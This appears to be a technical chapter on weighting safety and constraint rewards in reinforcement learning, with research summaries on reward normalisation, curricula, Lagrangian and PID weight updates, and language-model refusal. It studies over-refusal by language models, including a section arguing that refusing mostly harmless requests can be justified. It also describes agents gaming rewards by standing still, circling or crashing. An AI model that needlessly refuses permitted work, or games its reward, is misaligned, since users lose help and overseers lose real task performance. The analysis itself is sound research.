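Once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between answers may be mostly noise. He and colleagues illustrate this with four answers. One earns 0.04 on a reward the model has only begun to learn, and the others earn 0. On a reward the model has mastered, the first answer happens to score 0.03 below average and the second 0.03 above. When GRPO adds the two rewards, the first answer gets an advantage of 0 and the second gets +1.63, so training reinforces the second answer for a chance difference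 and gives the first no credit for its progress on the new reward.

Separate normalisation can make this worse. In a second example, GDPO scales noise of ±0.05 up to ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 it assigns to a real improvement.

SAW gives more weight to rewards that still vary. It sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For example, a mastered reward with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a coefficient of about 0.02. A reward with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.15 has a coefficient of 1.5, so it receives almost all the weight.

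With SAW, the model learned the format sooner after correctness levelled off, but final tool-calling accuracy improved only slightly. For the 1.5B model, it rose from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. For the 3B model, it rose by 0.1 percentage points with GRPO and 1.0 with GDPO. He and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times, which doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs. They tested only two rewards at a time, and they note that adding a constant to a reward changes the coefficient.

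This kind of rule may be unsuitable for rare but serious violations. If 99% of answers satisfy a yes/no property, its reward has a coefficient of about 0.1. A task with a 50% success rate has a coefficient of 1, so SAW gives the property only 9% of the weight, however harmful the remaining violations are. A designer can multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but here the property would need a priority of 10 to match the task's weight.

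Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. At the simplest setting, the reward for a property satisfied 99% of the time keeps 1% of its written weight. On mathematics problems, their method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. They warn that it does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has learned about the other rewards.

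### Rewards and penalties at different times

Discounting changes the effective weight when an action brings a reward at one time and a cost at another. If the cost comes k steps after the reward, its weight relative to the reward is w × γ^k. The table gives γ^k for two common discount factors.

| Delay before the cost | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 50 steps | 0.22 | 0.61 |
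| 100 steps | 0.05 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.97, a penalty that arrives 50 steps after the reward has less than a quarter of its written weight. If the reward arrives 50 steps after the penalty, the effective weight is 4.6 times the written one.

SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles with patterns of living cells, shows why a designer might still choose a low γ. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that earned rewards for creating new patterns and lost w times a measure of the damage they did to existing ones. Exploring agents often destroyed their own new patterns by accident a few steps later. With γ close to 1, the loss would nearly cancel the reward, and the agents would have little reason to create anything. The researchers used γ = 0.97. If an agent earns 1 for creating a pattern and loses 1 for destroying it 20 steps later,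 its net discounted reward is 0.46 at γ = 0.97, compared with 0.18 at γ = 0.99.

The same discounting would reduce the penalty for delayed damage to other patterns, but the researchers didn't vary γ in this task. They did vary it in a navigation task, where it had a weak effect on the overall score, possibly because walking into a pattern usually damages it quickly. The penalty weight mattered far more. Heavier penalties reduced the damage, but the agents didn't reliably learn to avoid fragile patterns and walk through robust ones at any setting.

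The effect of a distorted weight depends on where it lies in a sweep. In a third task, removing patterns, the exact weight made little difference while it was small. Once w reached about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and damage then fell to nearly zero as the agents stopped attempting the task. Doubling the effective weight would probably change little at w = 0.1 but could determine the outcome at w = 0.3.

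### Checks during training

The four-attempt example can serve as a quick test of the training code. The test passes four equal task rewards and one violation to the function that calculates advantages, first with w = 0.01 and then with w = 1. If the results are the same, the weight has no effect on prompts where all the answers get the same task reward. The batch should also include a prompt with mixed task rewards, because normalising over a batch with only one kind of prompt can hide the weight's effect.

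During training, it helps to record the share of such prompts and the standard deviation of each reward within its group. The GRPO trainer described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* already logs the average of each reward function and the average standard deviation of rewards within groups. If the code adds the weighted rewards before normalising, w × the cost's standard deviation divided by the task reward's gives the penalty's relative contribution within a group. If it normalises them separately, w × the task reward's standard deviation divided by the cost's gives the effective exchange rate. A large change in the ratio that applies means that the same written weight now has a different effect. If the method removes correlations, its effective weights also need checking for negative values.

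Comparing the lengths of the two gradients is a more direct measure, but it takes extra computation for each reward. In He and colleagues' experiments, a method that used separate gradients at every step made training steps 159% to 189% longer, so measuring occasionally is more practical.

Rescaling the rewards tests the whole training system. Multiplying both the task reward and w by ten should leave the best policy unchanged. If the results change by more than they usually vary between seeds, some other part of the training depends on the absolute size of the reward. Multiplying only the task reward by ten should reduce the constraint reward's influence in plain training, but not if the algorithm normalises each reward or rescales the gradients.

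When a violation occurs k steps after the reward for the risky action that caused it, the effective weight for that action is wγ^k. The delay k can be measured from sample episodes.

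## What if the property can be satisfied by doing less?

A robot that stands still never collides, and a language model that refuses every request never gives harmful help. Such policies get a perfect property score without doing the task. A learner may end up with one because the property's weight is so high that doing nothing is the best policy, or because it converges on doing nothing before it finds something better. The first problem requires a different reward, but changing the order of training can solve the second.

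### Why a learner gives up early

Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 20 for placing a cup on a shelf, and its movements in each attempt incur a penalty of 5, multiplied by a weight w. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time scores 18 − 5w on average, and an arm that never moves scores 0, so doing the task is better for any w below 3.6.

A beginner that succeeds by luck in 1% of attempts scores only 0.2 − 5w, which is less than the 0 it would score by keeping still if w is above 0.04. For w between 0.04 and 3.6, the best policy does the task, but keeping still scores higher early in training. At w = 1, moving scores higher only once the arm succeeds in more than 25% of attempts, and if the arm stops moving before then, it gets no more practice.

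In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024), Freitag, Ceder and colleagues found this problem in simulation. They added a penalty for large actions to 15 standard control tasks and trained with w = 0, 0.5 and 1. With ordinary training at w = 1, the learner failed to learn several tasks, including spinning an object with a finger and making a two-legged walker run. In those tasks, it mostly just avoided the penalty.

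### Learning the task first

Their remedy is a two-stage curriculum. The learner first trains on the task reward alone. Once its policy reliably chooses actions that have high value by its own estimates, training switches to the full weighted reward. The learner stores both rewards for every past step, so it can rescore old experience after the switch.

The curriculum made little difference at w = 0, as expected, and helped more as w increased. It didn't help with tasks that the learner couldn't master even without a penalty. It helped little with tasks such as balancing a pole, where small actions are already best.

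In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani tested a gentler version with the mixing weight λ. They kept λ at 0 until the task reward stopped improving, then raised it to its final value over 200,000 steps. The table compares this with using the final λ from the start, with results averaged over two learning algorithms with three seeds each.

| Tasks | Final λ | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
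|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 control tasks | 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| 12 control tasks | 0.5 | Weighted reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |
| Mobile robot | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| 4 robot-arm tasks | 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |

In the second row, the curriculum scored higher on the same weighted reward than training on the full reward from the start, so training on the full reward had missed better policies. In the finger-spinning task, one algorithm's weighted reward rose from 0.44 to 0.83.

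A curriculum changes which policy the learner finds, but not which policy scores highest. In the robot-arm tasks, success fell to nearly zero at λ = 0.75 with or without the curriculum, possibly because keeping still earned the most reward at that weight. In some other tasks, the curriculum lowered the weighted reward. Freitag and colleagues explain that this happened mostly where the ordinary learner neglected the task and collected reward from the other terms. In those cases, the ordinary learner came closer to maximizing the reward as written, so the reward needs changing.

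The two studies give conflicting evidence about why the curriculum works. In the 2024 study, resetting the neural networks at the switch did substantial harm, which suggests that the skill learned in the first stage was essential. In the 2026 study, networks reset at the switch soon recovered. The slower increase in λ may have given them time to relearn the task, but this test covered only two tasks with two seeds.

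Other researchers have used the same order. Ni and colleagues begin with no limit on violations, then lower the limit to zero in stages. *VLA-Stem* (2026) trains a robot without obstacles, then with fixed ones, then with moving ones. However, Freitag and colleagues note that a three-stage curriculum for autonomous trucks was largely ineffective. In their own 2024 experiments, some policies that had learned the task got worse in the second stage. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a curriculum can also leave a policy fitted to an intermediate goal. Because the first stage has no penalty, the learner may also practise many violations, which is acceptable in simulation but not on a real robot near people.

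### Episodes that can end early

As shown earlier, a bonus for each compliant step and a penalty for each violating step are equivalent if episodes have a fixed length, but they create different incentives if the policy can affect the length. Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal, and an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, crashes or has taken 100 steps. The table compares four behaviours at w = 0.2.

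| Behaviour | Steps | Violating steps | Score with a bonus | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 20 | 4 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| Circle safely | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Wander like a beginner | 100 | 30 | 14 | −6 |
| Crash at once | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

With the bonus, circling scores highest, and even clumsy wandering beats reaching the goal, because finishing the task loses the robot the bonus for 80 further steps. With the penalty, reaching the goal scores highest, but a robot that hasn't yet learned to reach it scores higher by crashing than by wandering.

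The same problem appears in imitation learning, where an agent learns its reward from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that agents with positive rewards at every step failed the task and always ran to the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. In an environment where episodes could end in other ways, negative rewards produced shorter episodes but fewer successes.

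Designers can choose the sign of the reward to suit the task. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses negative rewards for a landing task because the episode usually ends in success. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to walk and run, gives a constant bonus at each step to discourage ending the episode early. Prolonging the episode is less of a problem there because staying upright is part of the task.

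For their mobile robot, Freitag and colleagues scaled each behaviour term from −1 to 1 instead of from −1 to 0, so that the robot wouldn't learn to crash immediately. Possibly as a side effect, one algorithm trained on the full reward from the start had a higher average reward and slightly longer episodes than its curriculum version, but no more success.

A more general solution is to keep scoring until step 100 even if the episode ends sooner. After reaching the goal, the robot receives the bonus for the remaining 80 steps. After a crash, it either receives no further bonus or receives the penalty for all 99 remaining steps.

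| Behaviour | Corrected score with a bonus | Corrected score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal | 29.2 | 9.2 |
| Circle safely | 20 | 0 |
| Wander like a beginner | 14 | −6 |
| Crash at once | 0 | −20 |

The two scores now differ by 20 for every behaviour, so they give the same ranking. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments for learning algorithms, points out that many programs get this wrong by treating the end of an episode as worth zero. In one of its tests, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third, which ends the episode. If each step earns 1, the agent should keep moving between the first two states, and if each step loses 1, it should enter the third. An algorithm with a built-in preference for short or long episodes will fail one of the two versions.

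### Rules that apply only sometimes

Some properties have the form "if X happens, do Y". A policy satisfies such a property if X never happens. Suppose a table-clearing robot must gently put down every glass it picks up. Robot A picks up 100 glasses and puts 95 down gently, while robot B never touches a glass. If we count violations, A has 5 and B has 0, so B scores better although it has shown no ability to handle glass.

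If we measure the share of pick-ups that end gently, A scores 95% and B gets no score because it has no pick-ups. This describes the evidence more accurately, but the share is a poor reward because a robot can raise it by handling only the easiest glasses. A bonus for each gentle placement can also be exploited, since the robot can pick up and put down the same glass all day. The task reward therefore has to be given for clearing tables, and the designer should record how often X occurs.

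Training can also begin some episodes with a glass already in the robot's hand, so it can't avoid the situation. Canopy's verifier has a similar effect, because it checks the high-delay rule at every step, even when the actual delay is low. The network controller therefore can't satisfy that rule just by keeping queues short.

### Helpful and harmless language models

For a language model, refusing to answer is the equivalent of standing still. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues used separate human judgements to train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. The second model scores harmful replies above zero and safe replies below zero. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score within a limit. During training, they raised or lowered the penalty weight according to the measured harm score.

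They compared the adjusted weight with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model's replies against those of the original chatbot. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness over harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the adjusted weight improved on both.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. Each round added new human judgements, and the later rounds added prompts from people trying to elicit harmful replies, so the improvement reflects the whole procedure and not just the adjusted weight. The test prompts came largely from safety categories and from this kind of adversarial prompting, so they are a poor test of whether the model refuses harmless requests.

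Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to be safe, but they limited the average cost because that was easier to train. Very safe replies can therefore offset harmful ones. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 9, the average is 0. Needless refusals could even offset harmful replies if the refusals have a lower cost than helpful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the average limit, one with a high-confidence safety guarantee and the other with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs.

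### Measuring needless refusals

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to safety training that links refusal to every cue in a harmful prompt, including the harmless cues. For example, a model that has learned to refuse "How do I shoot someone?" may also refuse to say where to shoot a good photo.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to recognise harmful requests, refuse them and suggest safe alternatives. They also rewarded one version for recognising and answering harmless requests, to measure how much that reward helps. The table includes three models from other projects. False refusals are averages over three sets of harmless prompts, and safety scores are averages over two sets of harmful ones.

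| Model | False refusals | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.67% | 51.68 |
| SafeChain | 2.00% | 59.32 |
| STAR-1 | 35.00% | 94.26 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.67% | 97.05 |
| SAVeR² without the extra reward | 47.67% | 98.99 |
| SAVeR² with the extra reward | 22.33% | 96.05 |

Safety training without the extra reward made the model refuse ten times as many harmless prompts as before. Adding the reward cut these false refusals by more than half, to nearly five times the original number, and lowered the safety score by about 3 points. RealSafe-R1 refused more harmless prompts than either version of SAVeR² and was less safe than the stricter version, so some over-refusal brings no safety benefit.

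Comparisons across models also show that refusing more doesn't guarantee safety. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models. They refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful ones (r = −0.032). The model that refused 40.70% of harmless prompts still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. This is compatible with the trade-off in *SAVeR²*. A heavier weight can make one model both safer and more likely to refuse, while another model can do better on both measures because it distinguishes harmful requests more accurately.

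Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 combined a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. However, on tests of cyber-related coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

### Capability lost to safety training

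Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 examples of responses to harmful questions. One dataset contained direct refusals after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. The other, sampled from SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received harmful answers.

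| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on direct refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers but erased all the accuracy gained from reasoning training. SafeChain preserved most of the accuracy but left many harmful answers. Two other reasoning models also lost accuracy with both datasets, although one lost only 1 point with SafeChain.

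Safety doesn't necessarily require losses this large. The models learned by imitation, and the direct-refusal examples may have taught them to think briefly about everything. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. Rewriting the direct-refusal examples to resemble the model's own outputs improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% while maintaining safety. Accuracy also fell more when the training examples were less like the model's own writing.

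Sun and colleagues tried to avoid losing capability during reinforcement learning. They trained on reasoning problems alongside safety prompts and compared the two gradients. Their method removes any part of the safety update that would reduce reasoning performance. The 7B model's average over five capability tests fell from 65.50 to 64.82, compared with 61.75 for GRPO with a single safety reward. They describe this as effectively eliminating the loss, although the score on one coding test fell from 39.76 to 33.73.

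### Rewarding safe help

One remedy is to include harmless prompts in training and penalise needless refusals. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) mixes harmless prompts with harmful ones to keep the model from always refusing.

The size of the refusal penalty affects how cautious the model should be. Suppose answering a harmless request earns 1, answering a harmful one loses w, and refusing earns 0. If the model thinks a request has probability p of being harmful, answering is better when

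p < 1 / (1 + w)

The right-hand side equals 1 − λ. At λ = 0.9 (w = 9), the model should answer only if the chance of harm is below 10%. Adding a penalty of 1 for refusing a harmless request raises the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%, which is the same effect as reducing w from 9 to 4.5. A refusal penalty therefore makes the model less cautious, but it reduces both kinds of error only if training also helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

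Changing the training examples may make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated each refusal into a stock phrase and an explanation. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level. They conclude that the stock phrases teach the model to rely on superficial cues.

A second remedy gives credit for help only to the extent that it is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method, which multiplies a helpfulness score h by a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The made-up scores below show how this differs from an equally weighted sum.

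| Response | h | s | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Full answer, mildly unsafe | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Full answer, clearly unsafe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A bare refusal earns more than half as much as a safe partial answer under the sum but nothing under the product, so the product gives the model a reason to find something useful it can safely provide. But a bare refusal then ties with a clearly unsafe answer. OpenAI's helpfulness score breaks the tie by giving credit for clear explanations and useful alternatives. The product also doesn't make safety an absolute requirement. In the table, a mildly unsafe full answer beats a safe partial one, so the result depends on how strictly the safety score treats borderline violations. Setting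 the reward to zero below a minimum safety score would let helpfulness affect the ranking only among responses that meet the minimum.

Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the model trained with the new approach was safer on requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than 1 point higher on a 4-point scale. Part of that difference comes from the scale itself, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3.

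Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new approach also changed the examples used before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores.

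### When caution is the right result

Doing less is correct if every way of doing the task would break a non-negotiable limit. It can also be correct temporarily. For example, in the last stage of its training, the robot in *VLA-Stem* has to learn to wait for moving obstacles before continuing.

Refusing can be right even when most of the refused requests are harmless. With w = 9, a model should refuse a group of requests that each have a 15% chance of being harmful, if it can't tell them apart and has no safe partial answer. Out of every 100 such requests, it refuses 85 harmless ones on average to prevent 15 harmful answers. Anthropic deliberately made a similar choice for Claude Fable 5.1, whose separate safety filters block some harmless cybersecurity requests. It chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable in that area.

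Language models can also be too willing to answer. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta tested four models on 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or nonsensical. When the models should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred, they gave substantive answers 58.0% to 98.8% of the time. A reward that penalises every failure to answer would encourage this behaviour.

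In other cases, a model appears cautious because the test is flawed. If a safety test contains only harmful prompts, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Adding harmless prompts helps, but averaging the two scores still gives that model 50%. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

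Even then, evaluators have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests to an older model instead of answering them. The testing company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set measures what a user receives, and the second what the newer model does by itself.

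The test procedure can also produce refusals that wouldn't occur in normal use. Gupta initially found that one model refused a long series of ambiguous prompts. The pattern disappeared when each prompt had its own conversation, so it came from running the prompts in a single conversation.

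## Should the weight be fixed, adapted or replaced by a limit?

With the Lagrangian method, the designer sets a cost limit d, and training adjusts the penalty weight w until the cost settles near it. The method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Change the weight to max(0, w + η × (average cost − d)), where η is a step size.
3. Train the policy for a while on task reward − w × cost, then return to step 1.

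The weight w rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. If the limit is so loose that the best unconstrained policy already meets it, w should fall to zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes w as a value learned during training.

Spoor and colleagues used a starting weight of 1 and η = 0.035. The table applies these settings to a limit of 25 and three made-up costs.

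| Update | Average cost | Excess over the limit | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1.00 + 0.70 = 1.70 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.70 + 0.35 = 2.05 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 2.05 − 0.35 = 1.70 |

### An early version for deep reinforcement learning

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) used this method to train neural networks. The paper's proof that training ends at a policy within the limit requires the weight to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy adapts to each weight before the weight changes again. The proof also assumes that training can't get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit.

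They tested the method on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25% on average motor torque. The table gives torque and reward for three of them.

| Robot | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 100 | Adapted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |

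On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the adapted weight preserved far more reward than the fixed weights that met the limit, although on HalfCheetah it slightly exceeded the limit. On Walker2d, the policy met the limit without any penalty, so the weight should have stayed near zero, but the policy trained with the adapted weight lost more than four-fifths of the reward.

The comparison also gives the adapted weight an advantage, because Tessler and colleagues tried only one other fixed weight, 0.00001, which had little effect on torque. A fixed weight between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have done as well as the adapted one.

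### Overshoot and oscillation

In the example with three updates, the weight is 1.70 after both the first and third updates, although the cost has fallen from 45 to 15. This happens because the weight adds up every past excess. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it is often too high. The cost then drops well below the limit, the weight comes down slowly, and the cost may rise past the limit again before the weight stops falling.

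Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. Increasing η made the swings smaller and faster, and eventually removed them, but the return fell. With a large η, the weight jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so the learner got little steady training on the task.

They recognised the update as integral control, a rule from control engineering that responds to accumulated error. Engineers usually combine it with two other terms to make a PID controller:

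w = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The designer chooses the three K values, and K_I has the same role as η. The proportional term, K_P × excess, responds to the current cost. With K_P = 0.02, the weights in the example become 2.10, 2.25 and 1.50, so the penalty is stronger while the cost is high and falls sooner once the cost drops. The derivative term, K_D × latest rise, can raise the weight before a violation. If the cost next rises from 15 to 20, which is still within the limit, a K_D of 0.05 adds 0.25 to the weight.

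In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of K_I. The derivative term prevented overshoot in a task where the other two terms alone did not. Stooke and colleagues also divided the training objective by 1 + w so that a large weight would not cause huge changes to the policy. The resulting objective is the mixing form with λ = w/(1 + w).

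Damping also helps to find outcomes that no fixed weight can reach. In the earlier problem of minimising cos x with a limit on sin x, plain updates don't converge, because the weighted sum always has its minimum at one end of the interval. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer at every limit they tested once they added a large enough proportional term. The term has the same effect on x as adding K_P/2 × (sin x − ε)² to the sum, which can turn the right answer from a local maximum into a local minimum. For ε = 0.6, the sum's second derivative at the right answer is −1.25 without the term and −1.25 + 0.64 × K_P with it, so K_P has to be above about 1.95 to make that point a minimum.

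### How reliable is the damping?

Later researchers have had mixed results with PID updates. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain updates, even after considerable tuning. In one task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but 1% of episodes exceeded a cost of 83 with PID and 64 without.

Belouadah and colleagues point out that the extra terms add settings to tune. Tuning may get harder with several limits. In *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of settings kept costs steady near their limits when several constraints affected the same policy. Roy and colleagues showed that adapted weights can still succeed with five requirements.

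Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, changed the weight update in two ways. Their method starts with a target near the current cost and smoothly tightens it to the real limit, so the weight doesn't jump at the start of training. It also continually estimates how the cost is drifting for other reasons, such as noise and policy changes, and corrects the weight to compensate.

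The table gives the share of training during which PPO policies broke the limit.

| Task | Plain updates | PID | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a box with a car | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| Driving a racing car to a goal | 81% | 72% | 47% |

The gains were much smaller with some other learning algorithms. On the racing task with TD3, for example, the three figures were 75%, 73% and 71%. Even in the best result in the table, the policy exceeded its limit for two-fifths of training, so none of these methods is suitable by itself for a robot that must not cause damage while it learns.

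The group normalisation described earlier can also cancel an adapted weight, which may leave the policy far more cautious than the limit requires.

### Tuned, plain and PID weights on the same tasks

Spoor and colleagues compared both kinds of update with the fixed weights from their sweep, on the same tasks and cost limits. Each cell gives average return, then average cost.

| Task and limit | Tuned fixed weight | Plain updates | PID updates |
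|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292, 6 | 1,683, 25 | 1,444, 27 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089, 284 | 2,940, 315 | 3,366, 387 |

Among methods whose average cost met the limit, plain updates had the highest return in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining case, Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. PID's high return of 22.3 in the first row came with a cost nearly three times the limit.

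Plain updates met the limits most reliably. Their average cost exceeded the limit in four cases, by at most 11%, compared with seven cases each for PID and the fixed weights. Plain updates also needed no sweep.

Adapting the weight also made the cost more consistent between runs when the limit was 400. For Walker2d, the standard deviation of the cost was 319 with a fixed weight, 59 with plain updates and 25 with PID, probably because an adapted weight can rise in a run that turns out riskier than usual.

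The comparison is a weak test of PID. Spoor and colleagues used only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. With that setting, exceeding the limit by 20 adds only 0.002 to the weight through the proportional term, so there was almost no damping. K_I was also 350 times smaller than the plain method's η. If the weight is updated once per 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, and exceeding the limit by 17.5 throughout would raise the weight by about 3. The fixed weight that met the limit of 10 in Goal was 4.67, so PID may have failed there because its weight rose too slowly.

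### The case for stating a limit

Ramirez and colleagues argue for limits on grounds of accountability as well as optimisation. Anyone with suitable tests can check whether a model meets the limit "at most 1% of replies may be unsafe", but a safety penalty weight of 2 gives them no such requirement to check. Raising the limit to 3% visibly weakens the requirement, whereas lowering the weight from 2 to 1 can have the same effect and look like routine tuning. Their example is a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally. Its developers could lower the fairness penalty, gain some accuracy and report only the accuracy.

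This argument supports stating a limit more than it supports any particular way of training. A team could train with a fixed weight and still publish a limit that the finished model has to meet. The team would then need to retrain with a new weight whenever the model failed to meet the limit, so Ramirez and colleagues' evidence on tuning effort is relevant here.

In one example, a neural network may keep only half its parameters. A search over fixed weights took seven training runs to get within one percentage point of that target, while a constrained method can reach it in a single run.

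In their other test, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for an adapted weight. None of the fixed weights gave 70%. The 14 smallest gave at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The adapted weight reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, and the other five were too small to reach it in time. At the target, the classifier trained with the adapted weight had an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

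Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable fixed weight. They argue that a step size has a wide range of good values, which a weight often lacks. Adapting the weight slowed training by 5% for the classifier and 2% for the smaller network, which added far less time than a second run would.

They also consider several replies:

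- Fixed weights are practical, because they work with ordinary training code and need no extra machinery. Ramirez and colleagues answer that adapting a weight needs only a small addition to the same code.
- A moderately tuned weight is often good enough. They accept this for many applications, but not where compliance is non-negotiable.
- A penalty may suit a soft preference better, which they accept, as mentioned earlier.
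- Constrained training can oscillate or diverge. They concede that it may need damping and more tuning, but argue that a fixed penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight.
- A policy that meets a limit in training may break it on new data. They reply that the same is true of policies trained with a penalty.

Unlike a fixed weight, an adaptive weight can also reveal that a requirement is impossible to meet. If the weight never stops growing, the learner probably can't meet the limit.

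### Heating and cooling buildings

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared penalties and limits on one problem, controlling heating, ventilation and air conditioning in simulated buildings. A public competition scores controllers on discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues treated comfort as the requirement, meaning that every zone of a building should stay within its temperature band.

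The first comparison used controllers that plan instead of learning. At each step, a model predicts the result of every candidate action, and the controller chooses the action with the best predicted result. The hard-limit version considers only actions predicted to keep every zone within its temperature band. The penalised version can choose any action, but each degree outside the band adds a penalty of w. The table gives the competition score in thousandths, where lower is better.

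| Controller | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
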